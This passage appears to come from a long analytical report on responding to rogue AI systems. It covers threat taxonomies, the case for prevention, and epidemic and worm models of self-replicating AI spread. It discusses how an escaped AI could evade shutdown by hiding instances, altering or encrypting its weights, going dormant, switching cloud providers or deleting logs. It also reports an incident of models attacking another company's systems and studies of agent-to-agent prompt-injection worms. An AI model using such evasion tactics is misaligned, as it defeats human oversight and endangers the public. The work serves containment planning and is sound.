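A sudden jump in capability leaves less time still. It could happen if AI researchers found a much better training method and used it to produce a system far stronger than the one defenders had prepared for. If the new system has dangerous aims and a way to act on them, every other window in the table shrinks. Safeguards that would have contained an older agent for weeks might contain the new one for only minutes. Developers can recover some time by isolating a new system and testing it before they connect it to anything important, but this is prevention, and it works only if the isolation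 holds and the system does not deceive its testers.

If an AI carries out a single irreversible strike, defenders may be able to stop the AI but not the harm. Stix and colleagues distinguish between preventing the AI from taking further harmful actions and interrupting the process it has already started. If an AI helps release a pathogen, switching off its servers prevents it from doing more, but the disease keeps spreading and defenders have to respond with vaccines, masks and quarantine.

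The time to respond therefore comes before the release. An AI without its own laboratory has to order materials, hire people or deceive them, and each step could expose it. These preparations might take weeks, but they may look like ordinary research. If the AI uses several suppliers, each sees only a small part of the evidence.

### Slow dependence and fast accidents

People can lose control of AI even when no system is hostile. In what Gruetzemacher calls "slow capture," institutions come to depend on AI over years while people lose skills and oversight weakens. Society has plenty of time to respond, but responding gets harder each year because switching the systems off would disrupt more of what people rely on.

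Dependence on AI that builds slowly over years can end in a sudden incident. Stix and colleagues warn of a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could obtain, enough access and resources that one trigger could cause a loss of control. The trigger might be a system with bad aims or a malfunction. People may have a decade to avoid the vulnerable state but only minutes to respond once the trigger occurs.

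Gruetzemacher gives the example of a cascade, where AI systems react to one another faster than people can oversee them, as trading programs do in a stock-market flash crash. The remedy is an automatic circuit breaker, like those that halt share trading or shut down a nuclear reactor, which can trigger almost immediately. Against a hostile AI, Gruetzemacher prefers deliberate steps that people authorise and maintain until they have verified that the threat is gone, because an intelligent adversary adapts to the response. These steps would come too late if a hostile AI attacked faster than people could decide. Gruetzemacher allows for automatic measures in some extreme cases, but a false alarm could then do enormous damage.

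### Three ways to sort the threats

Several writers have tried to separate these cases. Gruetzemacher's classification, from May 2026, starts from the split between recoverable and unrecoverable cases, then divides the recoverable ones into adversarial and accidental. Adversarial incidents fall into four types, according to how capable the system is and how deeply it has embedded itself in infrastructure:

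| | Little entrenchment | Deep entrenchment |
|---|---|---|
| **Less capable** | Nuisance rogue | Replicating swarm |
| **Highly capable** | Self-exfiltration window | Entrenched rogue AI |

A rogue system becomes more entrenched while defenders wait, so classifying threats by entrenchment comes closest to classifying them by time. A capable system that has just escaped starts in the self-exfiltration window and then moves toward the more entrenched categories. An incident that is recoverable at first could be beyond recovery within days, so responders cannot classify it once and then follow a fixed plan.

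Stix and colleagues sort loss-of-control scenarios by harm. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios and kept the 12 that were detailed enough to estimate economic cost. "Deviation" covers failures that are fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control covers great damage that people can still contain, and "strict" loss of control covers permanent and maximal harm such as extinction. They put the border between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion, a US government threshold for a national-level event, adjusted for inflation.

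The graph plots the scenarios by severity and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), but both scores come from the same cost estimate. A cost of *c* dollars scores 100 × log₁₀(*c*) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴) on each axis, so a $1.4 billion disaster scores 62 on both. The graph therefore cannot distinguish a disaster that ends within an hour from an equally costly one that lasts for years, and that difference matters most to responders. The costs range from $30 billion to $550 trillion, so none of the 12 scenarios counts as a deviation, and four end in extinction. The method also omits gradual disempowerment because its outcome is too uncertain for a cost estimate.

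Sourbut's four types, from October 2026, are based on where a rogue system goes. It can break into someone else's computers, break out of its own confinement, escape fully, or infiltrate an organisation as an insider. The first two have already happened, while Sourbut considers the other two hypothetical but perhaps close. Responders can use the type to decide where to look first, but it does not by itself determine how much time they have to respond, since a break-in by a weak agent and one by a superintelligence would need very different responses.

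### Arguments about different scenarios

Accounts of the July 2026 incident use "escape" in different senses. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous attack on its infrastructure, and OpenAI disclosed days later that its own models were responsible. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described this as an escape from internal testing. Two months later, Sourbut used the same attack as the main example in an essay that calls full escape hypothetical. The two accounts are compatible because the models got out of their test environment and into another company's systems, which falls far short of becoming an independent population that nobody can shut down.

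In many arguments about response, the two sides have different scenarios in mind. People who say engineers can simply unplug a rogue AI are usually thinking of a misbehaving system on known hardware, and are largely right about it, while those who call unplugging hopeless are usually thinking of a hidden superintelligence or a swarm with its own weights. The 2026 incidents cannot refute the second claim, and *AI 2027* is no reason to neglect the monitoring of ordinary agents. Apollo Research warns that policymakers who treat all loss of control alike risk overreacting to minor failures and preparing too little for serious ones.

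Two people who both have a replicating population in mind can still expect such different growth rates that one thinks defenders would have a month to respond and the other an afternoon. Yudkowsky and Christiano's dispute over whether weak rogue systems will come first is about which row of the table describes the first threat defenders will face.

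## What a prevention-only strategy would have to achieve

If no response to an escaped system can work, prevention has to succeed every time. Every developer able to build a dangerous system must either decline to build it or keep control of it, for as long as the danger lasts.

### How small risks add up

Suppose that N developers each have a chance p of losing a dangerous system in any one year, and that one developer's luck has no bearing on another's. The chance that none of them loses a system in T years is then

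(1 − p)^(N × T)

With 10 developers, a 1% yearly risk and five years, this is 0.99 to the power 50, or about 61%. Each developer is 99% reliable in a given year, yet there is a 39% chance that at least one of them fails. The 1% is invented, since nobody has measured the real figure, and the result depends heavily on the inputs:

| Developers | Yearly risk for each | Years | Chance of no loss |
|---|---|---|---|
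| 10 | 0.1% | 5 | 95% |
| 10 | 1% | 5 | 61% |
| 10 | 5% | 5 | 8% |
| 10 | 1% | 10 | 37% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 30 | 74% |

For a 99% chance of five years without a loss, each of the 10 developers would have to keep its yearly risk to about 1 in 5,000. One careless developer can keep the overall risk high even if the others are careful. If nine eliminated their risk and the tenth ran a 10% risk each year, the chance of five years without a loss would be 59%, slightly lower than if all ten had run a 1% yearly risk.

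Failures would not be independent. Developers use much of the same software and similar training methods, so a flaw that frees one model may free others. If each developer's yearly risk stays at 1%, this correlation raises the chance that no model escapes. If all ten developers always failed together or not at all, the chance of no escapes in five years would be 0.99 to the power 5, or 95%. But any failure would release ten systems at once, which matters to someone who is counting on a response, though not to someone who thinks one escape is fatal.

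Developers also affect each other's risk. A near miss at one company may lead others to tighten their security, whereas a race may lead them all to take fewer precautions. The risk may grow as models improve. If each developer's annual risk started at 1% and doubled every year, ten developers would have about a 4% chance of getting through five years without a loss.

If responders could stop half of all escapes, the chance of going five years without an escape that they fail to stop would rise from 61% to 78%. Halving every developer's risk would have the same effect.

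### Why later remedies might come too late

Supporters of prevention can accept that this standard is severe and still argue that nothing else would work. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and one ball may be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He imagines a world in which anyone can make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A government that learned of this could not keep it secret for long, because other physicists would work it out, nor could it collect all the glass.

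Bostrom doubts that governments would act quickly enough if they waited until such a danger was in plain view. Someone has to explain why a remedy is needed, and governments have to negotiate it and set up institutions to carry it out. Holdouts can delay all this for decades, while a new technology might give only hours or days of warning. Decades of effort at nuclear disarmament produced only limited cuts, even though both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear war could annihilate them and disarmament could also have saved more than ten trillion dollars.

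Bostrom concludes that the means of stopping a catastrophe may have to be in place before anyone discovers the technology that could cause it. He does not claim to know that such a technology exists, but if it let one person kill billions, he thinks it would be unacceptable for "even a single state" to lack those means. In his most extreme version, everyone wears a camera and microphone around their neck, at a cost of perhaps $140 per person a year. He warns that such surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and he does not say whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

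His surveillance system would catch people while they were preparing an attack, so it is a form of detection and response built in advance. The argument about timing therefore supports early preparation of any kind. It favours banning dangerous AI over preparing a response only if even a fully prepared response would be too slow.

Researchers at MIRI make that stronger claim about superintelligence. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. The draft agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and would require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips,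 worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

Scher and colleagues want the halt to come before anyone trains a dangerous system. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can look for. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would also have to control the computers that could run it, which would be far more invasive. Because nobody can reliably predict how much training produces dangerous abilities, Scher and colleagues set the limits on training low.

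Scher and colleagues also doubt that better defences could replace a halt. Some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may remain cheap to carry out and extremely hard to stop. Defenders might eventually secure all critical computer systems, but attackers could have capable AI first. A superintelligence might also invent new kinds of weapon. Scher and colleagues think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology would be both catastrophic and too difficult to defend against. This forecast is about very powerful systems, and it gives much less reason to doubt that defenders could stop a swarm of weaker agents.

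To work, the halt has to cover every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. Research has to stop too, because better methods reduce the computing needed to reach a given ability about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, so its developer could train it without monitoring.

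Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist and that a covert project might defeat it. The draft lets countries keep their chips, so a country that broke the agreement could move quickly. The other members would have to detect the violation and respond, first with sanctions and then by disrupting the project. Even a halt therefore relies on detection and response. But the responders would be acting against governments and companies that still have to train a model, so they would have more time than they would against a system already at large.

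*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of prevention that does not depend on a treaty. Rival states would threaten to sabotage any project that seemed likely to give one country dominance or to escape that country's control. The sabotage could involve cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. This too works only if the rivals spot the project in time.

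### Whether prevention can keep up

Critics of relying on prevention expect the number of capable developers to keep growing. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, cite OpenAI's GPT-3, which took at least $4.6 million of computing to train in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing than GPT-3. If dangerous models spread in the same way, regulators would have to oversee ever smaller firms, and perhaps one day individuals.

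Safeguards can also fail. Bernardi and colleagues warn that users may strip them from open-weight models and that models may leak. Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company began sharing it with researchers on request.

Bernardi and colleagues therefore want society to complement controls on AI with adaptation, which means reducing the harm that a given system can do once it exists. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing fraudulent emails. A company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, train employees to recognise such emails, and keep some false documents on its servers so that stolen files are less useful. Bernardi and colleagues compare this to climate policy, where about 27% of the money goes to adapting to climate change and most of the rest to limiting it.

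Their argument is less convincing for a fast escape. In their example of lost control, institutions gradually hand decisions to AI systems, which leaves time to take the power back. They also concede that AI may advance faster than institutions can adapt, and that some harm may become permanent if unchecked even briefly. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) adds that an escaped model might continue to improve itself for months or years. Once models can improve quickly, the paper recommends caution about letting them spread until someone has shown that society can withstand catastrophic attacks.

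The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more hostile to prevention in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They oppose nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. They argue that the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread, training keeps getting cheaper, and malicious developers can ignore licensing rules. Even if nonproliferation succeeded, they argue, many applications would depend on the same few models, so one flaw could affect them all, and a country that had relied on the policy would be very vulnerable when a model leaked. They would rather invest in resilience measures such as early warning systems and better defences for critical infrastructure.

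Narayanan and Kapoor reach this conclusion partly because they regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative. They argue that a system would have to prove reliable in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones, and they treat deception as an engineering problem. That will not reassure anyone who expects a treacherous turn. They accept that some measures they favour, including open releases of models, might make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue these measures cautiously and be ready to change course, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, so a change of course would affect only later releases.

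The writer Derek Thompson argues that extraordinary restrictions could be justified because AI has dangerous abilities that even its developers do not foresee. Kapoor and Narayanan reply in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that nuclear controls were enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, and that AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. They estimate that restrictions would give governments a few extra months at most, and they say governments should use that time to prepare.

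Hendrycks and colleagues think AI chips are such a bottleneck. The two sides are partly talking about different things, because a shortage of chips limits who can train a leading model but does much less to limit who can run one after its developer has released the weights.

### How much time prevention was buying in 2026

According to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, closed models' lead over open-weight models shrank from nearly 10 months in December 2024 to between about 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. Earlier that year, the research group Epoch AI had put the average lag at four months.

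The estimated lag depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions, but by 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can train their models on public questions, so the longer figure may be more accurate. The lag in hacking ability also seems to be longer than three months, and the leading companies have stronger unreleased models.

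If a closed model became dangerous, a developer of open-weight models might have an equally dangerous one within a year. If that developer released it, prevention would depend on everyone who downloaded it.

Some people in the AI industry want to slow down. In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. They wrote that the tools for this do not yet exist. Amodei called for slower progress in September, and in November he proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His proposals include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still considers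 a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. He called the delay very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its rivals' work continued in the meantime.

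The proposed waiting periods would delay superintelligence by months at most. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and that a 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted as an experiment, would delay it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. In September, Amodei had hoped that pacing might provide an extra year or two.

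In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is far shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate one.

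Anthropic's six weeks were meant to make the next model safer and harder to steal, which a count of days of delay leaves out. Suppose the work halved Anthropic's yearly risk of a loss from 1% to 0.5%, while nine other developers stayed at 1%. The chance that all ten would go five years without a loss would rise from 61% to 62%.

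## Mathematical models of spread and containment

Defenders may still stop an escaped system if they can shut down its running copies faster than those copies make new ones. Epidemiologists compare rates of infection and recovery in a similar way, and their mathematics gives a rough test of which outbreaks a response could stop.

### The reproduction number

An outbreak's reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect. For an AI system that copies itself, R is the average number of new running copies, or instances, that each instance makes before someone shuts it down:

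R = successful copies per instance per day × average days an instance runs before shutdown

A stored file that never runs does not count. If R is above 1, the population grows, and if R is below 1, the population shrinks and eventually dies out.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose each instance makes 0.5 copies a day. Defenders stop 90% of instances after one day, but the other 10% stay hidden for 20 days. Then

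R = 0.5 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20) = 0.5 × (0.9 + 2.0) = 1.45

and the population grows. If defenders stop 98% after one day, R is 0.5 × (0.98 + 0.4) = 0.69 and it dies out.

| Share found early | Time to stop them | Time to stop the rest | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 day | 20 days | 1.45 |
| 90% | 6 hours | 20 days | 1.11 |
| 90% | 1 day | 10 days | 0.95 |
| 98% | 1 day | 20 days | 0.69 |

Stopping the visible instances four times faster does not bring R below 1, because the hidden tenth would keep R at exactly 1 even if defenders stopped the visible ones instantly. The hidden instances make 69% of the new copies in the first row, so defenders gain more by finding them than by stopping the visible ones faster.

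Populations with the same R can grow at very different speeds. The population in the first row doubles about every 11 days and takes about 15 weeks to grow a thousandfold. If the instances copied themselves ten times as often and defenders also worked ten times as fast, R would still be 1.45, but the population would double every 26 hours, and defenders would have days instead of months to find a better response.

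The example also assumes that instances stay hidden by chance, so a hidden instance's copies are no more likely to stay hidden than any others. In practice, the copies would share its software and probably its methods. *Epidemic amplification by correlated superspreading* (2025) describes a disease model in which people who infect many others tend to infect people who do the same. Even a weak tendency raised the size of a 1-in-100 outbreak from about 100 cases to about 1,000, although average R was below 1.

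Inheritance could reverse the reassuring result in the last row of the table, where a hidden instance makes 10 copies in its 20 days. Suppose 7% of new copies inherited their parent's status, hidden or visible, and the others hid only by chance. The population would then grow, even though defenders still stopped 98% of those others within a day.

### Copying before detection

*Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* (Fraser, Riley and colleagues, 2004) examines when health authorities can stop a disease without a vaccine or treatment. They can isolate people who show symptoms, then trace and quarantine their contacts. Both measures start with a visible case, so success depends on R₀, the reproduction number before any control measures, and on θ, the share of transmission that comes from people without symptoms.

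If isolation removes a fraction ε of the transmission that would follow symptoms, the reproduction number falls to

R₀ × (1 − ε + εθ)

With perfect isolation this is R₀ × θ, so each person must infect fewer than one other before symptoms appear. Fraser and colleagues compared four diseases:

| Disease | R₀ | Share of transmission without symptoms | Predicted control |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2 to 4 in Hong Kong | Under 11% | Effective isolation is enough |
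| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | 0 to 20% | Isolation with contact tracing |
| Pandemic influenza | Up to 21 | 30 to 50% | Very difficult even with both |
| HIV | Up to about 5 | Over 80% | Both would have done little early on |

HIV spreads less readily than smallpox but is harder to control by these means, because most transmission happens before the infected person looks ill. Control also depends on how effective isolation is. If SARS has an R₀ of 4 and a θ of 11%, isolation that is 90% effective reduces the reproduction number to 0.80, but isolation that is 75% effective reduces it only to 1.33.

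In a rogue AI system, the equivalent of a symptom is any sign that exposes an instance, such as a stolen payment card or odd network traffic. An instance that makes all its copies in the first hour and then behaves like an ordinary customer resembles influenza. Delays after detection have the same effect as late symptoms. If a cloud provider takes three days to act on a report, its shutdown will not stop the copies made in those days.

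Investigators can also do the equivalent of contact tracing. After seizing one instance, they can look for the addresses it sent its weights to and the accounts that paid for its servers, which could lead them to hidden instances before those reveal themselves. Fraser and colleagues found that tracing could cut transmission up to fourfold further when isolation was more than 90% effective. But they assumed that tracers found every contact immediately, whereas a rogue system could delete its logs.

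COVID-19 later proved a hard case by this measure. The best-fitting model in *High infectiousness immediately before COVID-19 symptom onset* estimated that 65% of transmission occurred before symptoms, above the range for influenza. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* adds that this share rises when authorities isolate visibly sick people sooner. The share alone therefore cannot show whether an outbreak is controllable.

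The same thing happens in the invented AI example. When defenders cut the time they take to stop visible instances from a day to six hours, R falls, but the hidden instances' share of copying rises from 69% to 90%. Officials who tracked only that share might conclude that a useful measure had backfired.

### How fast and how widely defenders must act

Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, are a closer comparison. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) simulated defences against a worm like Code Red, which had infected almost 360,000 machines in 2001. In the simulation, each infected machine tried 10 random internet addresses a second. With 360,000 vulnerable machines among about 4.3 billion addresses, each infected machine found a new machine to infect about every 20 minutes.

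One defence was a blacklist, which made every other machine ignore traffic from an infected machine's address after a set reaction time. The other was content filtering, which recognised the worm's code and blocked it wherever it came from. Moore and colleagues counted a defence as fully effective if it kept infections to 1% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours, in 95% of simulated outbreaks.

The blacklist had to react within 20 minutes. At that speed, defenders cut off each machine, on average, before it infected another, which is the same as keeping R below 1. Content filtering could take up to two hours because the filters stopped all further spread as soon as they were running. For a worm that searched ten times faster, defenders had 3 minutes with a blacklist or 18 minutes with filters to keep infections to 10%.

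Those figures are for the case where every network took part. When only the 100 largest internet providers filtered traffic, they covered 99.7% of the paths between networks, yet the faster worm still reached at least 18% of vulnerable machines. Quicker filters could not lower that figure, because the worm kept spreading along the remaining 0.3% of paths. Moore and colleagues concluded that containment would have to be automatic, start within minutes and cover nearly all paths.

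Closing a rogue AI's cloud accounts one by one works like a blacklist, so it succeeds only if defenders close each account before its instance makes a replacement. Recognising the weights file and blocking it everywhere would work like content filtering, with one deadline for all instances instead of a separate one for each. A system could evade this filtering by encrypting or slightly altering its weights. Moore and colleagues note that if a worm took a different form on every machine, filtering would be no better than a blacklist.

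Patching is also less effective against a worm that chooses its attacks as it spreads. Older worms carried a fixed list of flaws to exploit, so defenders could stop them by patching every flaw on the list. The test worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to work out a separate attack on each target, so patching one flaw blocks only one of its ways in.

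*Effective Delayed Patching for Transient Malware Control on Networks* (2025) criticises models that assume a patch is ready from the start, since finding the flaw can take days or weeks. Until the patch arrives, infected machines stay infected. An outbreak that would eventually die out could therefore pass the point of no return first.

Copying a large AI model takes longer than copying a small worm, but perhaps not much longer. The three-step chain in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes a step. The researchers had set up an easy target for each step, so copies in the real world would probably spend longer searching. But where easy targets are plentiful, many generations of copies would appear before any shutdown that took days to agree on.

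### Networks with a few very large hubs

Most of these calculations assume that machines have roughly the same number of connections, but real networks often have a few hubs with far more than the rest. *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2001) found that the usual threshold for an epidemic almost disappears in large networks of this kind.

In their model, infection passes along each link at a certain rate, and infected machines recover but can catch it again. The spreading rate λ is the infection rate divided by the recovery rate. If every machine had six links, an infection with λ = 0.1 would die out, because each machine would infect at most 0.6 others on average before it recovered. In a scale-free network with the same average number of links per machine, the same infection persists because hubs have so many neighbours that they keep catching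 it and passing it on.

The infection may persist at a very low level, however. The share of machines infected is approximately

2 × e^(−1/(mλ))

where m is half the average number of links. With six links on average, this gives about 7% for λ = 0.1 and only 0.25% for λ = 0.05. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani thought this explained why many real computer viruses lingered for months at low levels, even though antivirus software usually appeared within days or weeks.

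Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani also found that the ordinary threshold returns when the number of links per machine is firmly limited. Their no-threshold result applies less well to a rogue AI that can contact any internet address or rent a server from any company, because it is not confined to a fixed set of links. The result applies best to agents that influence one another through shared files and messages. In such a network, defenders could contain an outbreak to a tiny share of machines and still not eradicate it, and they would do well to protect the hubs first.

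### Models of AI agents that spread

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, ask what happens when rogue agents help each other break into computers. If N agents work together, their attempt to add more agents succeeds with probability p(N). Success adds κ new agents for each existing one, while a fraction μ of existing agents disappears during each attempt, for instance because defenders shut them down. The population grows if

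κ × p(N) > μ

If agents don't work together, p doesn't depend on the number of agents, N, so the population grows only if each agent is capable enough. If they do work together, p rises with N, and the population may shrink while it is small but grow above a critical size.

In one example, a group of agents must succeed in 20% of its attempts to make up for its losses. A group of 16 succeeds in 10% and shrinks. Each doubling of the group cuts the failure rate by about 2.4%, so a group larger than about 463 agents grows. If the benefit of teamwork were twice as strong, a group would grow once it was larger than about 86.

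A developer could therefore find that a small team of agents cannot sustain itself and still be wrong about a large one. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, while its published tests of agent teams on cybersecurity tasks used no more than 16 agents.

The same threshold could help responders, because if they cut a population below the critical size, the remaining agents would decline in number. This holds only if those agents do not get better at hiding or breaking in. Crawley and Tanaka also assume that computing power does not run short and that large groups are no easier to detect than small ones. They present a toy model and do not claim that any existing population is near its threshold.

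Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, considers agents that ask an operator for permission to start other agents. If each agent makes b requests and the operator approves a share p of them, each agent starts an average of R = b × p new agents. To keep R below 1, the operator must keep p below 1/b. With eight requests per agent, that means approving less than 12.5% of them. In simulations where the operator refused about 81% of requests, 65% of populations still reached 100,000 agents.

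With R at 1.1, many of these small simulated populations died out early by chance, so only 21% of those that began with eight requests per agent escaped. But if ten such populations started independently, there would be a 91% chance that at least one escaped. A cap on the total number of agents ever started was more reliable. With R at 2, 90% of populations escaped without a cap, but a limit of 4,096 starts contained all of them. An operator can enforce such a cap on its own computers, but nobody can enforce it on copies running elsewhere.

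Bad behaviour can also spread between agents that are already running, without anyone copying a model. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) define R as the number of agents a misbehaving agent passes its work to, times the chance that each continues the misbehaviour. In their tests, four AI systems took forbidden actions in 0 to 5% of normal tasks, but continued a half-finished harmful task in 40 to 95% of cases when told to. Wu and colleagues caution that these rates are not enough to calculate R, because their tests did not measure how often agents pass such work on in real use.

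*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports a simulation that did include repeated transmission. Researchers planted malicious instructions in files that 30 personal AI assistants shared while doing ordinary work. Early on, each infected assistant infected an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others. This average, R, fell below 1 as uninfected assistants ran out. More than half of the infected assistants infected nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of transmissions. Some chains of infection stalled for over 20 time steps, then resumed when another assistant opened an infected file. Clearing the assistants' memories would not have ended such an outbreak while the infected files remained.

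*AgentWorm* (2026) projects a much higher R, 21 to 32, for an attack that spreads between agents, but it assumes that people clean up only 5% of infections in each round of interaction. If they cleaned up 50%, the same equations would give an R of 1.6 to 2.4. The projection therefore depends as much on the assumed cleanup rate as on the measured success of the attack.

### Where the comparison with disease fails

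A virus can evolve, but a rogue AI system could also deliberately change its plan in response to what defenders do. It could copy itself quickly until defenders began to close accounts, then switch to another provider or payment method. The R that defenders measured last week would then be a poor guide to next week's spread. The formula for the number of copies would still be correct, but its rates would depend on the system's choices.

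Dormancy is a particular problem for these models because an instance that has stopped running makes no copies, so it drops out of the count as though defenders had removed it. The reproduction number R could therefore be well below 1 while stored files remained that could be run again after the shutdown ended, as in Gruetzemacher's hypothetical case.

A disease spreads only through people who can catch it, and a worm spreads only through vulnerable machines. An AI that steals or earns money can rent secure computers, so it may not need to break into any. Patching would not lower its copying rate, but checks on customers and payments might.

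The number of copies is also a poor measure of danger. In the example with R at 0.69, every 100 instances running when the measures began would lead to about 220 more before the population died out. That might be tolerable if they were clumsy agents that mined cryptocurrency, but if one of them could help release a pathogen, the population would still be dangerous while it shrank.

Hardware requirements help defenders. A respiratory virus can multiply in almost any susceptible person, whereas an AI model needs a computer with enough memory and suitable chips. In the tests reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, every open-weight copy ran on at least one data-centre chip, and the largest model used two. The worm that Guan and colleagues built could spread to weaker devices, but those devices had to rely on infected machines with graphics chips for their reasoning.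 Shutting down those machines would leave many of the other copies unable to plan an attack.

Scarce hardware also slows growth before defenders do anything. Suppose that copying attempts become less likely to succeed as fewer suitable machines remain free. A population that starts with an R of 1.45 would then stop growing once it had taken about 31% of the suitable machines. That limit might be a few hundred machines for a model that needs a rack of the newest chips, but far higher for one that runs on a single graphics card. Hardware scarcity would not limit malicious instructions that spread between agents already running, because the agents' owners have supplied the hardware.

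## What past computer worms and disease campaigns show

People have often had to stop diseases and computer worms that were already spreading. Records of these efforts show how long defenders took and what they missed, both of which mathematical models have to assume. The records omit outbreaks that nobody noticed, so they probably make detection look easier than it is.

### Control, elimination and eradication

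Public-health officials distinguish several degrees of success against a disease. Dowdle, in *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*, a paper from 1998, defines them roughly as follows:

| Term | Meaning | Must the measures continue? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The disease falls to a level that is acceptable locally | Yes | Diarrhoeal diseases |
| Elimination | No cases, or no infections, in a defined area | Yes | Measles in some regions |
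| Eradication | No infections anywhere, permanently | No | Smallpox |
| Extinction | The germ no longer exists in nature or in any laboratory | No | None |

A country that has eliminated measles has to keep vaccinating, because travellers can bring the virus back. Similarly, a cloud company that closed all of a rogue AI's accounts would have eliminated the AI only from its own servers, and copies running elsewhere could open new accounts.

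Health workers could stop vaccinating against smallpox while laboratories still held the virus, because the authorities believed, with less reason than they thought, that they knew where it was. In 1978, a laboratory accident in Birmingham, England, infected two people and killed one of them. The World Health Organization (WHO) then asked countries to destroy their stocks or hand them over, but it had no power to check, so the process relied on good faith, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Smallpox Destruction Debate*. In 2014, staff at the US National Institutes of Health found six forgotten vials, two of which held live virus, according to Relias Media's *Live smallpox long forgotten at the NIH*.

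The vials had harmed nobody in decades of storage. A forgotten weights file would be just as harmless until someone ran it. But files are much easier to copy and hide than vials, so a count of the remaining copies would be even less reliable.

### Why smallpox is gone and polio is not

Dowdle names three conditions that make a disease a good candidate for eradication: a tool that interrupts its spread, a practical way to find infections, and a germ that needs humans to survive. Smallpox and polio both meet the last condition, since neither has an animal host from which it could return, but they differ greatly on the other two.

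Everyone who caught smallpox showed signs of it, whereas fewer than 1% of polio infections are visible, according to *The Role of Research in Viral Disease Eradication and Elimination Programs* (Breman, de Quadros and colleagues, 2011). For each person paralysed by polio, about 150 others carry the virus without paralysis.

Because smallpox was so visible, poor detection could improve quickly. In 1967, countries reported 132,000 cases, but Breman and colleagues write that these were only 1% to 2% of the total, which implies 7 to 13 million. *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013) describes how the campaign that D. A. Henderson led found the rest. In Indonesia, health workers showed schoolchildren a picture of the rash, and the children told them which houses had it. In India, 130,000 workers searched villages and eventually individual houses. The first searches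 found tens or even hundreds of cases in places that had reported none, and workers found India's last case just over 18 months later.

Smallpox eradication teams vaccinated everyone near each outbreak they found. The vaccine gave long-term protection in one dose, survived more than a month at 37°C and left a blister that showed it had worked. The oral polio vaccine needs several doses and has to stay cold. It also contains a live, weakened virus that occasionally becomes dangerous again and spreads. One such outbreak in Nigeria caused 278 confirmed cases between 2005 and 2009. Defenders who released self-copying programs to hunt a rogue AI would run a similar risk.

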